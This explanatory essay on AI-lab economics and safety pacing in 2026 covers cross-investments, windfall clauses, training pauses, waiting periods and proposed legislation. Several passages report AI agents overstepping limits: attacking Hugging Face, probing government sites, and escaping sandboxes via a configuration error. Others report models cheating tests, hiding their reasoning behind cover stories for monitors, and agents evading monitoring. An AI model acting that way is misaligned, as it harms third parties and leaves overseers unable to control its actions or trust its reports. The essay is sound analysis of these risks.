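Microsoft (2025) valued its stake in OpenAI under the October agreement at roughly $135 billion, or about 27 percent of the company. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the arrival of AGI, whichever came first. The contract limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared, but the limits were far above what the leading models of the time needed.

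Within weeks, Suleyman announced his superintelligence team. So the agreement gave Microsoft a share in whatever OpenAI built after AGI, but also freed Microsoft to join the race itself.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI still said that their AGI terms had not changed. In April, Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), who had followed the AGI clause's changes, took this to mean that the clause was dead. The share OpenAI pays is 20 percent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

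Dropping the clause made the partners' interests less opposed, because Microsoft no longer loses its payments if OpenAI succeeds. In a hypothetical sale, a customer pays $100 for an AI service that costs $60 to provide. Microsoft earns $40 if it makes the sale with its own model. If OpenAI makes the sale, Microsoft gets $20 from the revenue share. OpenAI keeps $20 of profit, and Microsoft's 27 percent of that is worth about $5. Losing the customer to OpenAI costs Microsoft about $15 instead of $40, and most of the difference comes from the revenue share, which has a cap and ends in 2030. Microsoft's stake is probably below 27 percent by now, since later investors have bought new shares.

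When Suleyman made his remark about medals and said that there was not really a winning of AGI, his employer, Microsoft, owned more than a quarter of the lab that many people thought most likely to win. The claim was close to true for Microsoft because it would share in that lab's gains, which had little to do with diffusion. A lab that owns no part of its rivals would not share in their gains this way.

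Microsoft also earns money by supplying OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought it $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 30, about 11 percent of the company's total. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) gives an estimate that most of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI added much less to its reported profit, which in the quarter to June was $35.8 billion with its OpenAI investments counted and $35.3 billion without them (Microsoft, 2026).

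The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* describes Microsoft as now profiting mainly through its shares in OpenAI. That is fair if one counts the rise in their value, from about $13 billion invested to $135 billion. But Microsoft also sells OpenAI computing power, and with a customer this large, it has a strong reason to want OpenAI to keep buying more, regardless of how that affects the pace of the race.

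Microsoft and OpenAI still compete despite their partnership. Microsoft listed OpenAI among its competitors in its 2024 annual report. It now sells Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's, and it told investors in the spring of 2026 that the number of customers using both had doubled in a quarter. It also wants its own MAI models to nearly match each leading model within three to six months of that model's release, while costing far less to train, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Microsoft can accept being months behind partly because it owns a share of OpenAI, which is trying to be first.

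### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of it and Google 13.4 percent, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. At the offering price, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Together, the two companies had invested roughly $51 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all, but it can't convert any while it owns more than 12 percent.

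Neither company can vote its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the company's founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company chooses most of the directors. Google had no vote in 2025, when it owned 14 percent of Anthropic. Data Center Dynamics reported then that Google had no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings, and that its stake was capped at 15 percent.

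Google therefore can't order Anthropic to slow down or stop competing with Gemini. The stake could ease the race only by making Google less eager to win, and no public evidence suggests that Google has held Gemini back to protect its investment. The people who build Gemini may also care much more about beating Claude than about a gain in their parent company's accounts.

Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A bigger share of Anthropic's profits gives these companies more reason to help it, but each could also favor its own models or learn from what it sees of Anthropic's business.

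### Investors who own several labs

Some investors now have stakes in both leading startups, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own AI chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft complained about the deal but did not sue. In November 2025, Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft and Nvidia both bought more shares in the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI.

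An investor with equal stakes in every lab doesn't care which one wins. Economists call this common ownership and usually worry about it, because an owner of several competitors may prefer that they not compete hard. To people worried about the race to AGI, weaker competition may seem like a benefit.

An investor with shares in several labs may not want them to slow down if it also sells them equipment. Suppose it owns 10 percent of each of three labs, one of which will win a prize of 100 if the outcome is safe. Racing lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 90 to 70 percent, which reduces the expected value of the investor's shares by 2. Racing also leads each lab to spend 20 more on chips, and the investor bears 6 of the total through its shares. If it had no other stake, it would be 8 worse off and would want the labs to slow down. But if it makes the chips and keeps half of the price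 as profit, it earns another 30 and comes out 22 ahead. It then wants all three labs to go faster and doesn't care which one wins.

Even an investor that sells nothing to the labs would want them to be less careful than the public might want, because it would like its returns sooner and would count only its own losses in a catastrophe.

The contracts behind Anthropic's listing show how suppliers can reward speed directly. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) explains that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which are redacted in the public copies. A lab that gave up sales to do more safety work could miss a target and lose the money. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent on its chips. Anthropic pays no cash interest on the notes at first, but the 9 percent interest is added to the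 debt each quarter, so any unpaid balance grows by more than half in five years.

### Depending on a competitor

These deals also make it more expensive to stop training. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly, that comes to about $2.3 billion a month. A lab that paused training could use some of the idle machines for customers or safety research, but it would still have to pay for them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's compute commitments total roughly $800 billion, more than seven times what it raised in November.

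Anthropic relies on its competitors for sales too. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44 percent of its revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 percent in 2023. The cloud companies take a fee on each sale and can see some of Anthropic's prices and terms. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that they may keep scarce computing power for themselves or give it to "competitors in which they have invested".

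Even SpaceX, which owns Grok, sells computing power to Anthropic. The State of AI, a newsletter, says Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month through 2029. If so, Anthropic's growth helps fund a rival's next data center.

A supplier could in principle restrain a lab that depends on it by refusing to sell. But a supplier that also competes with the lab would gain from holding it back whether or not the lab was being reckless. And as long as the supplier profits from each additional chip, it has more reason to sell than to refuse. The clearest effect of these partnerships and investments so far is that more labs can afford to stay at the frontier. OpenAI would have been a much weaker challenger to Google without Microsoft's money, and Anthropic would have been a weaker challenger to OpenAI without Google's and Amazon's. Most of the formal models predict less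 safety when more labs compete at the frontier.

### What the regulators found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. In a report published a year later, its staff found that the cloud companies had received shares in the labs or in their revenue, along with some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The labs had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services.

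The staff were concerned that the deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, make it harder for a lab to change its cloud supplier, and give the investors technical and business information that nobody else had. The report did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry when she chaired the agency, was blunter in November 2026, saying that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

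The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same partnerships under its merger rules and decided that none qualified for a full investigation. It closed the Amazon case in September 2024 because Anthropic's British business was too small, and the Google case that November because Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had never gained control of it. An official stressed that the decision was about jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

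The authority did count one deal as a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft had hired Suleyman and most of his staff at Inflection and licensed the startup's technology. The authority approved the deal because Inflection had not been a strong competitor. The decision supports the gloomier reading of Inflection's story, in which an early and expensive entrant ended up as part of a larger company.

Regulators object to shared ownership when it makes companies compete less, because customers then pay more, whereas someone worried about the race might want less competition. The US Justice Department once proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but Data Center Dynamics reports that the department dropped the idea. A forced sale would have made Google's and Anthropic's interests more opposed, but it might also have left Anthropic less dependent on Google. Nobody has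 measured which effect would matter more for safety.

### A promise to share the winnings

Labs could also share the gains from AI without investing in one another. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which a lab promises in advance to give much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong's model of the race to test its effect on safety.

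Let *t* be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let *w* be how little a firm values the donated money, from 0 if a donation is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is worth nothing to the firm. Each dollar of donations is then worth 1 − *w* to every firm, including the losers. The clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − *t*)/(1 − *tw*).

Suppose *w* is 0.4 in the earlier race where the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1. Firms then value a donated dollar at 60 cents.

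| Share of the prize pledged | Enmity after the pledge | Leader's safety | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 87% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

With half the prize pledged, a safe victory is worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.3 to the loser. The runner-up has less to gain by undercutting the leader, so the leader can take more precautions. With 87 percent pledged, the leader can be completely safe. It gives away most of its winnings but still triples its average payoff, because it no longer has to take risks with its AI to stay ahead.

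The result depends on firms caring where the money goes. If *w* is 1, the clause shrinks the winner's payoff without giving the loser anything it values, so neither enmity nor safety changes. A pledge to causes that all the labs support should therefore work better than one that lets the winner choose the causes.

Bova and colleagues find that firms gain more from joining a clause when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors. In a typical race between two firms that don't yet know who is ahead, both would gain by pledging everything if *w* is at most about 0.4. Once they know their positions, the leader often has even more reason to want a clause, though it would prefer a weaker one than it might have signed earlier. A leader so far ahead that it can already choose complete safety has no reason to join.

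The paper suggests a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm can benefit from the others' restraint without making the promise. One holdout could then block the clause, and a real agreement would have to include labs in several countries.

The harder problem is that the winner might not pay. O'Keefe and colleagues recognized that a company with enough profit and power might be able to defy the courts. The model also treats the prize as something the winner can divide and give away. But if AGI gave the winner a decisive strategic advantage, sharing the profits would not give its rivals any say over how it used that advantage.

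OpenAI has already tried a version of this. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. The October 2025 restructuring removed the limit because investors preferred ordinary shares. The nonprofit got about 26 percent of the company, with a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. That could still be an enormous donation. But OpenAI gave up the original promise after six years, long before there was any windfall to share, because it needed capital to keep competing.

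## What does a lab achieve by slowing down alone?

A lab that slows down alone gains time to make its own models safer, and its closest rival sometimes takes similar steps. But it delays dangerous AI very little, because other labs keep working. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back for short periods in the second half of 2026, after each had rewritten its older promises about when it would do so.

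### What the labs had promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

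This promise would make Armstrong's race much safer if the leader believed it. The leader could take full precautions, however small its lead, because the runner-up wouldn't try to overtake it by taking fewer. But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help, and companies usually find it easy to fault a competitor.

OpenAI's Charter promise to step aside seems to have lapsed. The company published new principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) found no mention of stepping aside in them. In June, OpenAI (2026) described the new set as the five core principles that guided its work. There is no public record of the company ever using the Charter clause.

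Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can loosen its own rules if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote in April 2025, "we may adjust our requirements". It must announce the change, judge that the change adds little to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause training if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. A year later, Anthropic added that it might lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the general pledge to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while competitors went ahead.

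Under the February version, if Anthropic has a significant lead, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", or until the lead is gone. A lab two months ahead might therefore have to wait two months. Public models were tied on Epoch's index in late November, which suggests that Anthropic had no lead then and didn't have to delay, though its unreleased models may have been further ahead.

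A lab may have good reason to set conditions like these, because whether an unconditional promise would do better depends on the game. In the stag hunt, a rival that believes the promise will slow down too, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would take advantage of the promise and go Fast.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first paused some training in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, along with many other jobs that did not yet meet new security rules. OpenAI was also worried by early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in the company's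 framework.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the attack. Even the higher figure is 0.15 percent of the $10 billion that Pejic says OpenAI took in during the third quarter. The lost research time probably mattered far more, though work on products for customers continued.

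The second pause, in late September, covered training of OpenAI's most advanced models. OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.

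Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a more specific cause for OpenAI's pause. In September, one of the company's research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, less than a week after announcing the pause, but did not tell the public until October 23.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before it resumed training without internet access. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run code on other people's systems. This is the best evidence that even a short pause can produce useful safety work, some of which helped people outside the lab. OpenAI might have been able to run the same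 tests without pausing, but it would have been training powerful models behind defenses it hadn't finished checking.

Outsiders could confirm only part of this. Brotli's maintainers published a record of the flaw and released updated versions. But METR and Redwood Research, which earlier in the year had found several ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, said they hadn't verified the company's fixes for those problems.

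On September 28, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". By late November the company was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. The extra time may have helped, but outsiders can't tell without comparable results for GPT-6.1 Astra.

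### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that did not follow an incident. He wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on safety by January.

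Amodei described the delay as a loss of time in a close race, but outsiders have little way to check this. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining other models and been about to spend its time and compute on their later training anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside would blow the whistle if the public statement were a cover for racing ahead. METR's team had left Anthropic on October 29, so it wasn't there to watch. Embedded evaluators with access to training schedules and records of chip use could settle the question, if Anthropic let them publish what they found.

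Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei called the wait experimental and a small first step (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement and could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long as Anthropic has promised to wait on its own.

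The promise lets Anthropic use a new model for safety research immediately. But people outside the company can't see when its researchers start using the model for other work, and an embedded evaluator would need usage logs to check. Outsiders may also disagree about which models advance the frontier.

Anthropic had begun moving staff to safety work months earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security from April onward, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that each team had to meet security goals before returning to its old job. Anthropic mainly gave up faster product work by doing this. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Amodei's November essay also describes moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. Anthropic would probably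 give up more by moving those researchers, since they keep it at the frontier, but the public can't easily check who works on what.

### How much time a delay buys

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. The effect is small because Anthropic is continuing its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

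Lifland expects more from waiting periods, if labs keep them up throughout the takeoff. His median estimates are:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. All of them are very uncertain.

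A waiting period slows a lab more than a single delay does because it applies again to each new model. Suppose a lab needs 60 days to build each generation of AI and can't start on the next until the wait is over. A 14-day wait makes each cycle 23 percent longer. If AI speeds up the work so that a generation takes only 20 days, the same wait makes the cycle 70 percent longer. The wait would slow a real lab less, since its researchers could keep using the previous model, but the effect would still be largest when progress was fastest.

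A delay may also just change which lab reaches AGI first. Suppose a lab is *L* weeks ahead of its nearest rival and delays all its work by *d* weeks, while the rival continues at the same speed. The first AGI then arrives later by *d* or *L* weeks, whichever is smaller. For example, a lab that is five weeks ahead and waits six postpones the first AGI by five weeks and reaches it one week after its rival. If the lab was already behind, its delay doesn't postpone the first AGI.

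This helps justify Anthropic's February policy, under which a delay can end once the lead is gone. After that, waiting would let a rival build AGI first without postponing it. This reasoning changes if rivals depend on the leader's work, for example by distilling its models, because they would then slow down too. It also leaves out accidents during training, which a lab can reduce by pausing even when it is in second place. In Gan's model, for instance, a lab that nearly stops capability research on its own still achieves about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab.

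### Models that labs keep to themselves

Labs can also finish a model and limit who uses it. In 2019 OpenAI first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, then released the model in stages over the rest of the year. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares this with Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026. Anthropic said Mythos could find thousands of unpatched security holes in every major operating system and browser, and offered it to only around forty companies.

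Limiting access to Mythos gave those companies a chance to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. But an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to get into the model on the day of the announcement, which shows that a restricted release depends on the security of everyone who is allowed in.

By November 2026, the dispute inside the labs had moved beyond limited releases. Parekh summarizes an Axios report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed their company's most capable internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

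The report gives two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at finding ways to cheat. The most advanced models also show signs of hiding their reasoning, or of writing a harmless-sounding "cover story" for the people monitoring them, which would make tests that rely on reading a model's reasoning much less useful.

These accounts make it harder to believe that all the labs' warnings are marketing. Some sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety, a message a company is unlikely to want to spread. But the sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a large minority or a small one. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even when that was costly, and that keeping a model internal does not by itself make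 it safe.

The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's last point, since OpenAI's agents escaped during training. A lab can also use a withheld model to build a stronger one. If labs released less but trained just as much, customers would see a slowdown while the labs kept competing in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Anthropic's waiting period therefore addresses a danger that limits on release do not.

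### Whether rivals followed

Anthropic and OpenAI took several similar steps within a few months. A few weeks after OpenAI's first pause became public, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training. Fortune describes new monitoring at both companies. OpenAI's system alerts staff to suspicious activity and pauses the work if they can't resolve the alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic's system blocks actions that look like escape attempts. METR worked inside Anthropic from August, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar program with METR and three other organizations.

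The companies seem to have influenced each other, but each also had its own problems to fix. Anthropic had seen Claude take unauthorized actions in tests. According to Axios, the company had deliberately removed the models' usual protections against hacking, and in one case a misconfigured outside test environment allowed internet access. Two labs that discover the same weakness may both pause without either reacting to the other. The White House accord had also recommended embedded evaluators to the whole industry.

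Anthropic's November delay is a better test of what slowing down alone achieves, because no incident prompted it. Within hours, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Altman pointed to OpenAI's September pause. He did not match Anthropic's delay with a new pause.

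A lab's disclosure seems easier for rivals to match than a delay, since sharing data gives away some information but doesn't stop anyone's work. After OpenAI published data on how its models had improved in pretraining, Anthropic published its own on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) described this as "responding in kind" and noted that labs rarely share such data.

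There is no public sign that Google, Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese labs slowed down or sped up in response to these pauses. Zuckerberg had already rejected a coordinated slowdown in September. OpenAI did not visibly lose its place either, since its best public model was level with Anthropic's in late November, after two pauses. This suggests that labs can pause for a week or two without falling behind. It is much weaker evidence about how far a lab would fall behind during a six-month pause, or whether a rival would match it.

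### Marketing and sincerity

In September, Altman told OpenAI staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Critics suspected he had other motives. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, pointed out that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company in that position loses less by pausing, because it can use some of the chips freed by the pause to serve customers.

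*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls OpenAI's November statement a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". OpenAI proposes limits that rise as safeguards and human abilities improve, so they could in principle allow any level of capability. Whether the limits restrain anyone depends on who decides that the safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its six-week delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, according to ABC News. Share prices move for many reasons, so this doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a public company can't survive such a delay. It also makes the marketing explanation more plausible, because the announcement may have done Anthropic little harm.

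Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is left no choice by circumstances. Even a delay with a commercial motive can be useful if the lab does the safety work. Lifland sees value in practicing a waiting period before anyone needs a long one. Lawmakers can also more easily require a measure that a leading company has already tried. Parekh adds that if governments won't force the industry to slow down, the labs' own fears may be the next best way to slow it.

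Amodei considers stopping altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The commenter who noticed the staff transfers defends this position as a bet. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. By that estimate, stopping alone would lower the chance to 60 percent.

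A short delay is harder to judge. If Anthropic has a 60 percent chance of being first, the overall chance of a good result is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60, or 72 percent. Suppose a delay lowers its chance of being first to 50 percent. The delay then improves the overall chance only if the safety work done in that time raises Anthropic's own chance of success from 80 percent to more than 84 percent. If it reaches 85 percent, the overall chance rises to 72.5 percent, but if it reaches only 82 percent, the overall chance falls to 71 percent.

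The result depends heavily on Anthropic's belief that it is the safer lab. If OpenAI believes the same about itself, each lab will see the other's possible victory as a reason to keep its own delays short. They can't both be right, but they could both accept an equal delay without changing their minds, because neither would give up its place in the race.

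## Can the labs agree to slow down together?

The leading labs have agreed to outside checks on their safety work, but not to a limit on how fast they develop AI. By December 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted such a limit. They disagree about how to measure progress, and American competition law makes it risky for them to agree on a limit among themselves, so a binding one would probably have to come from a government.

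### What makes cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all worked with OpenAI at the time, listed five conditions that help competing developers cooperate on safety. The first two are that developers trust each other to cooperate and that all of them gain a lot if they do. The next two are that a developer loses little if it cooperates and another defects, and that it gains little by defecting itself. The last is that everyone does badly if nobody cooperates.

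Trust matters because a lab has to guess what its rival will do. The other four conditions reduce how much trust it needs. In the stag hunt above, a lab should choose Careful only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Each change in the table lowers that threshold.

| Condition | Change to the stag hunt | Chance of a careful rival that a lab needs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 1/2 |
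| Larger shared gains | Both Careful pays 5 each instead of 4 | 1/3 |
| Less loss if a partner defects | Careful against Fast pays 1.5 instead of 1 | 1/3 |
| Less advantage from defecting | Fast against Careful pays 2 instead of 3 | 1/3 |
| Larger shared losses | Both Fast pays 1.5 each instead of 2 | 1/3 |

If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone isn't enough to sustain an agreement to slow down. The agreement has to change the payoffs, for example by penalizing a lab that breaks it.

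Two of these conditions improved in 2026. The Hugging Face attack made shared losses easier to imagine. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said on a podcast that labs might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare. The shared gains from slowing down may have grown too. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He believes researchers can learn more from today's models, and that labs could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two to study them.

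Labs probably have more reason than before to break an agreement to slow down, because a head start is worth more if a lab can use it to speed up its own research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees a real desire among the labs to slow down, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026). But he fears that a company that slows down alone will hand control of the technology to one that doesn't.

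### Letting outsiders watch

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, though he doesn't insist on their order. Frontier labs would let in embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators by itself, but the other two steps need cooperation from rivals or governments.

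The evaluators matter most for trust. They would check that a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. They could also let labs verify an agreement without sharing their secrets with each other. OpenAI won't want to show Anthropic its training schedule, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR found at the company. But METR has worked inside Anthropic and has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each lab only whether the other was keeping to an agreed limit.

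Amodei draws on the example of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But even supervisors with legal powers can fail to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had been too slow to force changes. An evaluator that a lab invites in has only the access the lab grants, and the lab could hide a sensitive project. So evaluators can make an agreement much easier to trust, but somebody else has to be able to act on what they find.

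### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. As Parekh notes, the legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What it would require | Who would check | A possible loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a lab starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Mainly the lab | Treating a new model as a minor update |
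| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests, with a government power to block training and internal use as well as releases | Government agencies or testers they license | Choosing a lenient tester |
| Embedded evaluators | Access roughly like an employee's | The evaluators | Keeping projects away from them |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones | A qualified agency | Making many small improvements |
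| Pacing the frontier | No training or use beyond set capability levels without matching gains in safety and security | Government | Keeping measured ability just below a level |

Giving government the power to block models would change labs' incentives most, because a lab that rushed to build a model could then have it blocked. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process, so that officials can't block a model through "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments, because the science of assessing these risks is still immature. Two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model's safeguards had kept up with its capabilities.

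Lifland would rather cap the compute that labs use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure safety, and the cap resembles the common rule on research shares in Gan's model. A lab could still cheat by recording research compute as compute used to serve customers, or by renting chips through another company. Even an honest lab would keep advancing as better algorithms got more out of each chip, so regulators would have to tighten the cap over time.

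### How much a waiting period would buy

The speed limit is the most original part of Amodei's outline. He wants to prevent "full RSI", in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. He doesn't want to ban uses of AI that labs have relied on for years, such as writing code that filters data or making calculations run faster. Under the speed limit, the newest model couldn't join capability research until people had had time to study it, so nobody would have to define exactly where acceptable help ends. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

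*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. In this simulation, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by only about four months. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. If each extra day of waiting kept adding about the same delay as in these results, a one-year delay would take a wait of about six months. Under his outline, the agency could extend the wait that far, but six months is at least twice the starting period he suggests. Lifland's estimate of a delay of several months comes from the same forecasting group, so the two results aren't independent, and an error in the group's model of takeoff speed would make both wrong.

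The law would also have to define a "significantly" more capable model. Suppose it set the threshold at a three-point gain on Epoch AI's index. At the 14 points a year that Epoch measured, a lab that upgraded its internal model every two months would gain about 2.3 points each time and never have to wait. Regulators could close this loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that had gone through the full waiting period.

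Safety work would be exempt from the wait, but it overlaps with research that improves capabilities. A researcher who teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful for research. Even with the usage logs, an embedded evaluator would often have to judge what a project was for.

### OpenAI's yardstick

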